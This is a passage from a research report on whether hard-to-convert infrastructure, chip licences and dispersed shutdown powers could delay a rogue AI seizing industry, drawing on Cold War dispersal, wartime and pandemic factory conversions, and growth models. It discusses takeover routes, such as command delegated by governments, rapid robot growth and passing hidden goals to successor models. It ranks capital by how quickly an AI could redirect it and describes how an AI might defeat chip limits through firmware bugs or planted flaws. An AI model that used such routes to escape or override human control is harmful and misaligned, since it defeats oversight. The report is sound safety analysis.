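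The Survey's staff considered what the same bombs would do to American cities, and recommended partial dispersal in 1946. Little happened until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In August 1951 President Harry Truman issued a *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*. It applied mainly to new and expanding plants, because breaking up established centres might make the remedy "worse than the ill". Plants that met the dispersal standard would get preference for tax relief, scarce building materials, emergency loans and defence contracts.

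The standard was 10 to 20 miles from dense industry or population. According to Galison, communities applied it by drawing circles on a map around every cluster of 16,000 defence workers or 200,000 residents, joining the circles into a target zone, and measuring ten miles outwards from its edge. Factory owners had to attach the map when applying for the tax relief.

Congress had rejected a stronger policy a month before Truman's order. Time magazine reported that members from the industrial states of the north-east and Great Lakes had combined to defeat a bill that would have forced new defence plants into less populated areas inland. Time also reported that officials soon gave up their own plan to move arms plants inland, partly because there weren't enough workers and materials to build the houses, schools and utilities the plants would need.

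By June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief under the programme. This figure doesn't measure how much relocation the programme caused, because, as Galison notes, housing shortages, land prices and racial tension were already pushing people and businesses out of the cities. The programme seems to have done little for security. That year, Time reported in *Better Defense and Better Business* that 15 accurate hydrogen bombs could still destroy two-fifths of the country's industrial capacity, and that the Pentagon was deeply worried by the lack of progress.

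The aircraft industry shows why dispersal was slow. The Air Force had begun withholding some new contracts from the crowded coasts, and had told Boeing to move a missile project out of Seattle. In *The Wild Blue Chip Yonder* (1955), Charles Murphy found that manufacturers doubted their best engineers would leave California. He also found that the Pentagon didn't seem to know how large a concentration was too large, or whether dispersal was worth its economic and social drawbacks. The head of one steel company estimated that dispersing a quarter of the country's steelmaking would cost about $10 billion. By 1960 there was "no active program of dispersion", according to a congressional hearing quoted by the bookseller J. F. Ptak (2015).

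This record is discouraging for anyone who wants to relocate industry as a precaution, and relocation would protect less against an AI than against a bomb. Moving a factory 15 miles puts it outside a blast but leaves it on the same network. Changing who may give it orders, or which software it runs, wouldn't require new towns, so the American experience is less useful for judging how hard those changes would be.

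### Why dispersed computing is harder to shut down

Dispersal protects whoever controls the sites. If a rogue AI controlled them, people would face the same problem as the Allied bombers, having to attack hundreds of small units that kept working when others were destroyed.

The danger is greatest for computing, because an AI that can copy itself needs only a few sites to survive. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An AI that captured one of these companies might gain a great deal, but officials who wanted to switch off most of the world's AI chips would have only a few companies to contact. The rest is harder to trace, and Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the total to "Other" owners, outside the large cloud companies, the leading AI developers and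 the known Chinese customers.

Dispersing sites can slow an AI's takeover, but it can also slow people's response. To illustrate with invented site numbers, suppose the five companies could shut down their data centres within a day, and the other 29% of computing power was spread across 2,000 sites. Inspectors closing 20 sites a day would need 100 days to close them all. If dispersal had raised the number of small sites to 10,000, the same inspectors would need 500 days, more than a year longer, and they would have to find every site first.

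Dispersal creates the same difficulty in communications networks. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a telephone and data network with no central exchange, so that it would survive a nuclear attack. Galison reports that with about three times the minimum number of links, nearly 75% of stations would probably survive and stay connected. The same design would protect an AI spread across the network from people trying to cut it off.

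Buterin wants both wide access to AI, so that no single system gets far ahead, and an international treaty regulating the most advanced hardware. These goals partly conflict, since a treaty is easier to enforce when the chips are in a few known places. Buterin responds that the secure hardware people need for defence would also help inspectors verify a treaty.

Germany's fuel shortage suggests another way to reconcile them. Scattering its factories didn't help the German air force once its aircraft had no petrol. Similarly, a rogue AI couldn't use scattered chips for long if they all needed licences that people could refuse to renew. People could also cut off the electricity to a data centre that has no generators of its own. An AI might try to capture the licensing authority or the grid operator, so the power to refuse should be dispersed too. Several bodies in different countries, using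 different software, could each have the power to stop a group of chips but not to run anything on them. The AI would then have to win over all of these bodies to keep the chips working.

Letting more bodies stop a data centre would expose honest owners to more false alarms. If ten bodies could each stop it, and each did so by mistake once in ten years, it would be stopped by mistake about once a year. Requiring any two of the ten to agree would prevent most of these mistakes, but the AI could then prevent a stop by capturing nine bodies instead of all ten, and people would have to wait for a second body to decide.

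## The sceptics' case: a capable AI would go around the limits or outgrow them

All of these proposals assume that a rogue AI would have to redirect capital that people had built for something else, and that this would take a while. A sceptic can doubt both assumptions. Most of the material for the sceptics' case comes from work on other subjects. Cotra was defining milestones for forecasts, and Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was estimating how fast an automated economy could grow. Their conclusions are still a problem for anyone who relies on the design of chips or robots to limit a rogue AI.

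### Governments may hand over command themselves

A rogue AI would not need to convert anything if governments had already put it in charge of their factories and armed forces. Cotra expects something like this by the time of "AI production supremacy", when the industries that make and power AI would produce more without people than with them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI systems capable of this would also do better without human help at nearly any physical task with a measurable result, including blowing something up, so an army with people in it would lose to a fully automated one. Cotra expects that by then every country will rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

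Governments could get there through a series of decisions that each looked sensible. Binder points out that an automated economy would need no defence workers to build its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. If automated economies doubled their output every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older essay by Holden Karnofsky, makes the same point about the whole economy. It argues that because AI is profitable, people will by default deploy huge numbers of AI systems everywhere, perhaps with direct control of robots and weapons.

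Making machines hard to convert offers little protection when the machines are weapons. A bottling line is fairly safe in the wrong hands because it can only fill bottles, but a missile's only function is the one people fear. Local keys and chip licences don't help either if the government has appointed the AI to hold them. The AI could betray people by giving different orders, and conversion would take only as long as the orders took to arrive.

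One reply to this argument is that it describes the end of a process that would take years. Cotra guesses that AI will be just about able to do AI research by itself within a couple of years, will matter more to that research than people do about two years later, and will do it better without people within another year. Robots would then still have to spread through the mines, power stations and chip plants. Limits on conversion could matter a good deal while governments were delegating more work but hadn't yet delegated their defence.

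Governments can also delegate some powers to an AI and keep others. For example, an AI can fly a drone that only a person can arm. Such arrangements would let a government keep the final say, but they can't stop it from giving that up. It would be most tempted to do so in a war, when waiting for a person's approval might mean losing a battle. The sceptics seem right that infrastructure design can't protect people from an AI that their own governments have put in command.

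### Better planning finds new uses for old machines

Much of the cost of converting a machine goes into working out how to do it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* gives the example of industrial robot arms, which are stronger and more precise than human arms. Most of them still repeat the same motions in a fixed cell because they can't sense their surroundings. Engineers have to plan every movement in advance, which costs several times as much as the arm itself. An AI with human-level abilities could work out the process, adjust it along the way and handle exceptions, so most of the engineering cost would disappear.

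Suppose switching a robot arm to a new product costs $150,000: $120,000 for engineers and $30,000 for new grippers and fixtures. If an AI did the engineering for almost nothing, the cost would fall by almost 80%. An owner who had counted on the original cost to keep the arm on its current product would have much less protection than they expected.

Intelligence also makes up for crude hardware. Binder notes that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of manual tasks, believing them beyond existing robots. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Even Lee, who is more sceptical than Cotra in their debate, grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs.

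Even with a plan for refitting a factory, someone has to take out the old equipment, run cables and pipes, and connect the new machines in whatever space is left. Binder considers this work among the hardest to automate. In Binder's breakdown of the tasks that an automated heavy industry would need, more than half require no body or disappear. About 6% consist of driving or operating machines, 8% of reading instruments and inspecting things, and 33% of manual work. The occupations that repair and install equipment account for only 18% of the manual work, but refitting a plant depends heavily on them. Binder guesses that a few percent of the tasks couldn't be automated today, mainly threading cables and working by feel in places the worker can't see. The problem is worst in older plants, which were designed for human hands.

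If a few percent of the work still needs people, that is enough to hold up a conversion, because a machine with one cable unconnected doesn't run. But the delay won't last long if the AI can hire people to connect the cable. Binder expects workers who have lost other jobs to do such tasks under AI direction, so this defence depends on whether they know what they are helping to build.

Owners could also weaken the defence without meaning to. Binder suggests that new plants will have connectors that a machine can join and parts that slot onto pins, which would spare robots the work that is hardest for them. These changes would make the plants cheaper to run and maintain, but also much quicker to convert.

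### What old capital is worth to a new owner

Binder also estimates, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, how much a very good planner could gain by repurposing existing capital. The United States has fixed assets worth roughly $50 trillion, much of that in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing robot economy would need less of. The imaginary planner can tear down any of these assets and reuse the components to build factories and power stations. This would shorten the time needed to double energy production by at most a few months, even if the planner recovered an unrealistically large share of the assets' value. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and most of the surplus is housing, which is hard to turn into good factories.

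The first of these reasons wouldn't apply to a rogue AI. Binder's planner has to maintain people's living standards, but an AI that didn't care about people could also take the capital that feeds and heats them. The second reason would apply whatever the AI wanted.

This result also limits what can be gained by making capital harder to convert. If an AI would gain only a few months by converting shopping centres and car parks, then preventing the conversion would delay it by only a few months. The capital most useful to it is in machine shops, steelworks and power stations, which already make what it needs, so it would have to take command of them but not retool them much. That is another reason to put local control in such plants first, instead of trying to make all capital equally inflexible.

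### New machines could soon outnumber old ones

Even if the limits on every existing machine worked perfectly, they would protect people less and less as new machines without them came to outnumber the old ones. That could happen quickly once robots build robots.

Binder's estimate, published in August 2026, starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow while supplying one another. In this model, output doubles roughly every year with no new technology. The present economy grows much more slowly, mainly because it can't manufacture workers. Without more workers, extra factories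 would stand empty, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

Less favourable assumptions slow this growth without stopping it. With construction delays, output still doubles in well under two years, and if the economy reinvests only half of its output, it doubles every 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder assumes that robots cost ten times as much and need ten times as much computing, and gets a doubling time of just over two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a different method and gets faster growth. It calculates that a humanoid robot costing $100,000 could pay for itself in under six months, so the number of robots might double within months if factories could be built fast enough.

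The share of capital that is old follows directly from the doubling time. If the total stock doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years it is 2^(*t*/*D*) times its original size. Even if every old machine is still running, the old machines make up

$$\frac{1}{2^{t/D}} = 2^{-t/D}$$

of the total. With yearly doubling, that is 12.5% after three years, so limits that covered everything at the start would cover an eighth of the stock. At 20 months per doubling the figure is 29%, and at six months it is under 2%. Wear would reduce it further, and so might scrapping, since Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure.

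But three years is too soon by Binder's own account. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow that fast immediately, and *Part 2* calculates how long it would take to change that mix. Binder treats energy production as the best single proxy for the size of the economy. The table shows how long the initial capacity would take to fall to a given share of total energy production, if none of it wore out.

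| Assumption | Half | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year from the start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Binder's transition, with machines running their usual hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Binder's transition, with machines running around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Construction delays would extend the 2.4 years to about four. That period also begins only when AI and robots can do all the work, which they can't yet. A forum user who reposted the same interview, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

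A commenter on *Part 1* thought that leading-edge chipmaking could plausibly hold back the rest of the economy because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chip plants are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could compensate by spending more on them, but admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of the model. If the commenter is right, existing chips and chip plants, and any limits on them, would stay important for longer than the table suggests.

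### Rules for new machines, and the need for a seed

Fast growth makes limits on old capital obsolete, but the same arithmetic favours limits that apply to new construction. If every machine built from now on had to have a local key, and the number of machines doubled every year, 87.5% of them would have one after three years. Ordinary replacement would take far longer to spread the new standard.

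*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast, relies on rules of this kind. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a discussion of the scenario, quotes a provision under which the two countries monitor robots and computing and let production grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If production grew fourfold every year, robots from before the agreement would be less than 2% of the total within about three years.

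Some of the scenario's rules deal with convertibility directly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* proposes that if production of consumer chips roughly doubled, governments could cap ordinary chips but allow unlimited numbers of chips redesigned so that nobody could train AI on them. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to make chips that are harder to convert. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another rule, which would let each country destroy its rival's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Either the rival would hold a kill switch, or the data centres would be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. This rule is meant to guard against a cheating government, and a rogue AI that got hold of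 the switches could use them to sabotage the data centres but not to run them.

Rules on new construction bind only the builders who obey them. Suppose 1% of the world's industry ignores the rules and doubles every year, while the rules slow everyone else to a doubling every two years. The rule-breakers would catch up in about 13 years. They would never catch up if the rules did not slow everyone else. A rule that everyone can accept and that barely slows growth may therefore be safer in the long run than a strict one that slows its followers more.

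An AI that wanted to build its own unregulated industry would also need something to build it with. Binder has a simple model of this in *Part 2*. A self-reproducing robot sector starts from nothing, reinvests all its output, and each year receives a share *s* of what the old economy produces. If it grows by itself at a rate *g*, and needs capital worth *k* years of the old economy's output to match that economy, it does so after

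$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{gk}{s}\right)$$

years. In Binder's example, with a seed of 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, this takes about five years. With a seed of 0.1% it takes about twelve. Cutting the seed by a factor of 130 gains only seven extra years, or about one doubling time for every halving.

A rogue AI's seed is whatever existing capital it can take over, so limits on old machines would delay its growth by some number of years without lowering the growth rate afterwards. A seven-year delay would be long in AI, but to get it, people would have to keep over 99% of the potential seed from the AI, and they would then still face an economy that doubled every year or so.

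### Routes that need little existing industry

Robots and factories may not be the only way for an AI to gain physical power. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss the possibility that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research and develop small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient this way before it had enough robots, and finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that an industry of such machines wouldn't be held back by the predators, disease and food shortages that keep fruit flies from multiplying at full speed.

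Self-copying machines are troubling because of how fast they could multiply. One kilogram of machines that doubled every week would grow to about a billion tonnes in 40 weeks, if it found the energy and materials. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take 40 years. An AI with machines that doubled weekly would hardly need to redirect anyone's factory, so limits on robots, plants and machine tools would be irrelevant.

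Nobody has built anything like this, though. Lee expects that enough smart AI would eventually figure something out, but thinks it could take a new technological paradigm and several decades. Lee points out that aircraft surpass birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Research also depends on existing laboratories, instruments, computing power, and people or robots to run experiments that often fail. Limits on chips and a need for willing staff might slow the research, even if they could not control its results. How much they would slow it depends on how far a superintelligence could get by thought alone, which Cotra and Lee also disagree about.

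### When a delay is worth having

Two of these arguments, if they are right, mean that hard-to-convert infrastructure would fail outright. It can't protect people from an AI that already commands their armies, or from one that can grow an industry out of a laboratory. Better planning and fast growth are less damaging to the case because they shorten the delay, and a shorter delay can still be enough. If better planning cut the conversion time from eight months to six at the plant where people needed five months to respond, they would still have a month to spare. If it cut the time to four months, the AI would finish converting the plant a month before people could respond.

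Extra time is also useful if the rogue AI might lose its position while it waits. Suppose a developer replaces its model every six months, and each new model has a 70% chance of sharing the old one's hidden goals. A six-month conversion would have to survive one replacement, while a two-year conversion would have to survive four, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The protection would be weaker if the models deliberately passed on their goals, as one does in AI 2027.

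Researchers could use a delay to learn how to align AI systems. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time. If the work needs three more years, a three-month delay would help little, while a three-year delay could give researchers the time they need. Readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario disagreed about whether time is valuable in itself. One welcomed any delay because it gives people longer to come up with "some miracle". Another explained that the scenario favours slowing down only to the extent that it lets alignment research outpace AI progress.

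That condition is harder to meet with limits on infrastructure than with the treaty in *AI 2040*. The treaty slows the development of AI, whereas making a factory hard to convert slows only a rogue AI's use of it. In the meantime, the AI may become more capable and find a quicker way to convert the factory. If nobody suspects anything for two years, people could therefore end up worse off than they were at the start.

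Delaying a rogue AI is much more useful once people know about it, particularly in a fast-growing economy. If they still control industry that doubles every year, holding the AI back for two years after discovering it gives them time to quadruple their capacity.

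## How convertible industrial capital has proved to be

The time people could gain by making factories hard to convert depends on how long ordinary factories take to convert. Companies and governments have often switched plants to new products, in wars, during the pandemic and for profit. They did so openly, with willing workers and suppliers, so these conversions are only a baseline. A rogue AI could convert plants faster because it plans better, or more slowly because it has to hide.

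### Growth before and after a shock

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly manufacturers could expand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They collected past cases in which a shock forced the makers of complex goods to expand, and compared the annual growth multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after the shock. The last two columns of the table are derived from the first two.

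| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
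| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplied the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2, a range that leaves out rubber and drones. Makers of four-legged robots now double their output every 10 months, and a similar increase in growth would shorten that to five to eight months.

These figures cover whole industries, so they don't separate converted plants from new ones. American car factories did switch to military vehicles. But the rubber industry, which has the highest multiplier in the table, started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding. Because it started so small, its fast growth is weak evidence of how easily existing plants could be converted.

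Total drone production grew modestly, but the total understates the growth in the small piloted drones used in Ukraine. Their production started in artisans' workshops, without factories, and grew to more than 2 million a year. Making car plants hard to convert wouldn't do much to slow a rogue AI that wanted drones like these.

### Refitting a car plant

Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took 8 to 10 months to change from petrol to electric vehicles, though this was still a change from one kind of car to another.

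Tesla has since tried a more ambitious conversion at its factory in Fremont, California, where it replaced a car line with one for its humanoid robot, Optimus. It built the last cars on the old line on 9 May 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Removing the line took 46 days, as Dnistran reports in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. On 21 October, less than five and a half months after the last car was built, Tesla announced that the first robots to meet its standard for mass production had come off the new line. However, it had announced the change in January and had presumably planned it for longer.

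Reaching volume production is taking much longer. The new line is designed to make a million robots a year, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year, according to a Chinese account of the results, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was making several hundred a week in September, which is at most a few per cent of that target. A plant's conversion time therefore depends on how much output the new owner needs. A rogue AI that wanted a few hundred robots to seize a site could have them within months, but an army would take much longer.

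Tesla mostly reused the building, the site and its connections, and tore out the old production line. Specialised car-making machines wouldn't have slowed the conversion much, because whether machines can be put to other uses doesn't matter if the owner plans to scrap them.

The conversion was also public, and the local government welcomed it. In *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026), the City of Fremont said it was "delighted" that Tesla had chosen Fremont. A rogue AI acting through a company's lawful managers might get the same welcome.

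The value of a plant that resists conversion also depends on how fast someone could build a new one instead. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Blocking the conversion of an American plant could therefore delay an AI by well over a year. In China it might cause no delay, because a new factory would be ready about as soon as a converted one.

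### A billion robots a year

The writer Benjamin Todd reaches a much larger number. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, points out that carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, and asks what the world's car factories could do if they switched to robots. The estimate works by weight. The factories make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, a robot weighs about 80 kilograms, and Todd assumes that half the capacity survives the conversion:

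$$\frac{90\text{ million} \times 1{,}500\text{ kg}}{80\text{ kg}} \times 0.5 \approx 840\text{ million robots a year.}$$

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and suggests the industry might get there in under five years. The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Todd asks readers who know manufacturing for corrections and warns that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might run short. Without the car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

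Weight is the weakest part of the calculation, because a kilogram of humanoid contains far more motors and joints than a kilogram of car, which is mostly body panels, glass and seats. Denain and Rivière counted these parts. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The robot in their parts list needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. That limit is about 30 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025, but a billion robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times present output.

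The limit will rise, because reducers, unlike chips, don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière think makers could expand output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand jumped. If the jump came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Manufacturers would then have to double output about every three and a half months to get from 10 million to Todd's billion by the end of 2032.

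People with experience of factories tend to side with Epoch AI's researchers here. One reader told Todd that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because each large car plant depends on a region of suppliers, and guessed that robots would need 20 years to go from laboratory to mass production. Musk made the same point on Tesla's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, saying that Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its cars from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain". In the debate with Cotra, Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to mass deployment, partly because Waymo has working self-driving cars but still needs years to build up its fleet.

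Todd's figure assumes five years of ordinary human effort and looks too high for that. Denain and Rivière assume the same, with human engineers, managers and workers in charge throughout, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Neither estimate covers a conversion directed by a superintelligent AI. Todd guesses that such an AI could expand production 2 to 10 times as fast as people have in the past. If that speedup applied to refitting a car plant, the work would take between three weeks and five months instead of 6 to 10 months. The lower end is hard to believe, since Tesla needed 46 days just to clear the floor, but even five months is no longer than the response time in this report's earlier example.

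### Ventilators from car-parts factories

In the spring of 2020, the American government expected to run out of ventilators. Most ventilator plants made only tens of machines a week, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*, so the government turned to carmakers.

General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator company, held their first calls on 17 and 18 March (General Motors, 2020). By mid-April they had delivered ten ventilators from a converted car-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The plant later reached a rate of about one every seven minutes, and they delivered the 30,000th on 31 August.

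Ford adopted a simpler ventilator design from a company called Airon, which made three a day. Police Magazine reported that Ford planned to make 7,200 a week, more than 300 times Airon's rate, and to finish 50,000 by 4 July. Ford shipped the last one on 28 August. It was late because it had to find new suppliers for roughly a third of the parts, according to Transport Topics' *Ford Ends Ventilator Production After Making 50,000*.

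Both companies converted quickly compared with the wartime cases, but not quickly enough to meet the need. General Motors' contract called for just over 6,000 ventilators by the end of May and the rest by August, well after the expected peak of the pandemic, as Michigan Public (2020) noted. People trying to slow a rogue AI would likewise hope that any conversion it attempted came too late to serve its purpose, even if the engineering succeeded.

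The carmakers had two advantages that a rogue AI might lack. First, they copied machines that already worked, and the original makers taught them how. Britain also asked newcomers to invent ventilators, but Derek Hill, a professor who advised some of the teams, told the Science Media Centre that expanding production of existing designs had worked better than novel designs from talented people with no experience of ventilators. Second, the carmakers had plenty of willing workers; Ford used 1,100 employees, according to The Henry Ford's *pNeuton Model A-E Pneumatic Ventilator, Signed by Rawsonville Components Plant Employees, 2020*.

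The conversion at Ford's plant would have been harder to notice. The plant made the ventilators in a separate part of the building, and from May the rest of it was producing pumps and battery packs again with no loss of output. An inspector who checked only whether the plant was shipping its usual goods would have seen nothing unusual.

### What specialised equipment is worth to someone else

Economists have approached convertibility through resale prices. If a machine is useful only to its present owner's industry, outsiders should offer little for it. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, followed the equipment of three aerospace plants in southern California that shut or wound down after the Cold War. They recorded who bought more than 20,000 lots, and for 127 valuable items from one plant they also knew the original price and age. Apart from a small constant and an adjustment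 for rebuilt machines, their model of the sale price *S* is

$$S = (1-\alpha)\,K, \qquad K = I\,e^{-(0.090a - 0.0013a^2)}.$$

Here *I* is the item's original cost in current prices, *a* is its age in years, and *K* is what it would be worth if it had lost value only through ageing. The discount α measures the further loss from selling it. A machine tool that cost $100,000 would be worth about $46,000 after ten years of ageing alone. Machine tools had a discount of 63%, so this one would sell for about $17,000.

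The discount was larger for more specialised equipment. It was 42% for forklifts and 84% for profilers, cutting machines at least 75 feet long that shape pieces of wing and fuselage. Overall, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of its value after allowing for age. Other aerospace companies paid about 40% more than outsiders did for comparable items.

About three-quarters of the equipment by value left the aerospace industry. Metalworking and machinery companies bought 28% of it, and dealers another 23%. A wind tunnel capable of 270-mile-an-hour winds went to a company that rented it to bicycle helmet designers, who didn't need such speeds. Ramey and Shapiro had no data on how soon buyers used the equipment, but thought many machines were probably running again within a few months. This equipment may have been easier to convert than most. An auctioneer rated aerospace equipment 10 out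 of 10 for how well it sells to other industries, and steelmaking equipment 2.

*Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, by Kermani and Ma, extended the comparison to nearly 50 industries. American companies that reorganise in bankruptcy have to estimate what their assets would fetch if the company closed and sold everything over six months to a year. Kermani and Ma collected these estimates from about 400 cases between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would fetch 35% of their book value (their cost less depreciation). The figure was 62% for transport services, 50% for electricity and gas companies, 38% for makers of transport equipment and 35% for makers of electronic equipment.

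Three physical properties explain nearly 40% of the differences between industries in how much of their value assets recover: how much the assets cost to move, how much custom design they needed, and how fast they wear out. Kermani and Ma estimate that assets that cost nothing to move, needed no custom design and never wore out would recover roughly their full value.

### Why a low price can mislead

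A lathe that sells for a quarter of its value still cuts metal as well as it did the day before. The seller bears the loss, but an AI that seized the lathe would not, so a 28% resale value does not mean 72% protection against redirection.

Much of the discount also comes from having to move the equipment. Ramey and Shapiro set aside two huge pieces that buyers had to take apart and reassemble, and which sold at a discount of about 96%. An AI that took over the plant could use them where they stood. Kermani and Ma's estimates likewise cover assets sold mostly one by one, without the workers and organisation that make them productive. For the typical company in their bankruptcy cases, the operating business was worth about twice as much as the assets sold separately. A rogue AI that kept the staff working would control that larger value, which is another reason to make sure that staff can refuse.

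Prices also depend on the market. The plants Ramey and Shapiro studied were selling equipment while their industry was shrinking. Darmouni and Sutherland (2023) found in *Investment When New Capital Is Hard to Find* that when the pandemic made new equipment scarce, companies bought used equipment from more distant and less similar firms. The same machine can therefore look more specialised in some years than in others.

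A high resale price can also mislead. In a comparison that Ramey and Shapiro report, used airliners sold for close to full value to buyers who wanted them as airliners. That price shows that airliners change owners easily, but not whether they can be used for anything except flying.

Resale prices are a better guide to which machines outsiders find useful at all, and here they support the case for specialised machines. Forklifts keep more of their value than profilers because more people can use them, and a rogue AI would probably also find forklifts more useful.

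### Which capital is easiest to convert

The table ranks five kinds of capital by how quickly a rogue AI could put them to a new use, assuming it already had command of them and nobody had added limits. The times for car plants come from actual conversions, but the order and the other times are judgements.

| Rank | Capital | What a new use would need | Conversion time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
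| 1 | AI chips | New software | Minutes to hours | Judgement, but cloud companies routinely switch chips between customers' jobs |
| 2 | General-purpose robots | New instructions, and sometimes new tools or training | Days to weeks once their software can handle unfamiliar tasks | Judgement |
| 3 | Power plants | Switching, if lines to the new user exist; otherwise new lines | Hours with existing lines, months or years without | Judgement |
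| 4 | Car plants | New production lines and suppliers | 5 to 10 months to first output, longer for volume | Measured in a few cases, with human managers and willing staff |
| 5 | Chip plants | New patterns for a different chip; almost complete rebuilding for any other product | Months for a different chip, probably years for anything else | Judgement |

Robots have the least certain place in this ranking. Lambert reports that Tesla's humanoids have hands that break and AI that can't generalise, so at present a rogue AI might be able to refit a car plant faster than it could teach the robots an unfamiliar job. Most of that obstacle is in software, and if a developer solved the problem, a single update could move every robot already sold into second place.

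Power plants are hard to rank by convertibility because they can make only electricity, but electricity can run almost anything. Kermani and Ma's recovery rates give the same order as the table, with power companies first, vehicle makers second and electronics makers third. However, the last two are only three percentage points apart, and price is a weak guide to convertibility.

A low convertibility rank doesn't make capital safe, because a rogue AI that wanted chips could leave a chip plant unchanged and redirect only its deliveries.

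## Whether chip limits would hold against an AI running on the chips

A rogue AI could put AI chips to a new use within hours, faster than it could redirect any other capital, so people would rely heavily on the limits built into the chips. Engineers designed most of these limits to stop a person who buys a chip, smuggles it abroad or takes it apart in a laboratory. But a rogue AI would already be running on the chips, in their intended location. It might also write the firmware that manages them or help design their replacements.

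### An attacker without a laboratory

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers, all of them human. Companies that want to avoid the cost of a licence would mostly work through software, by altering poorly protected firmware, disguising their workloads or exploiting a mistake in the licence-checking code. A well-funded private group in a country with lax laws could also measure a chip's power use to find its secret keys, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but Ansari considers editing thousands of chips economically implausible even for them. A state could achieve more by planting a hidden flaw during design, packaging or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

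A rogue AI doesn't fit any of these tiers. It can't cut into a chip without human accomplices, but it might be better than any company at finding mistakes in code. An attack that exploited such a mistake on one chip would work on every chip of the same model. If the chip's designer used the AI in its work, the AI could also plant a flaw as a state would, but without needing a spy.

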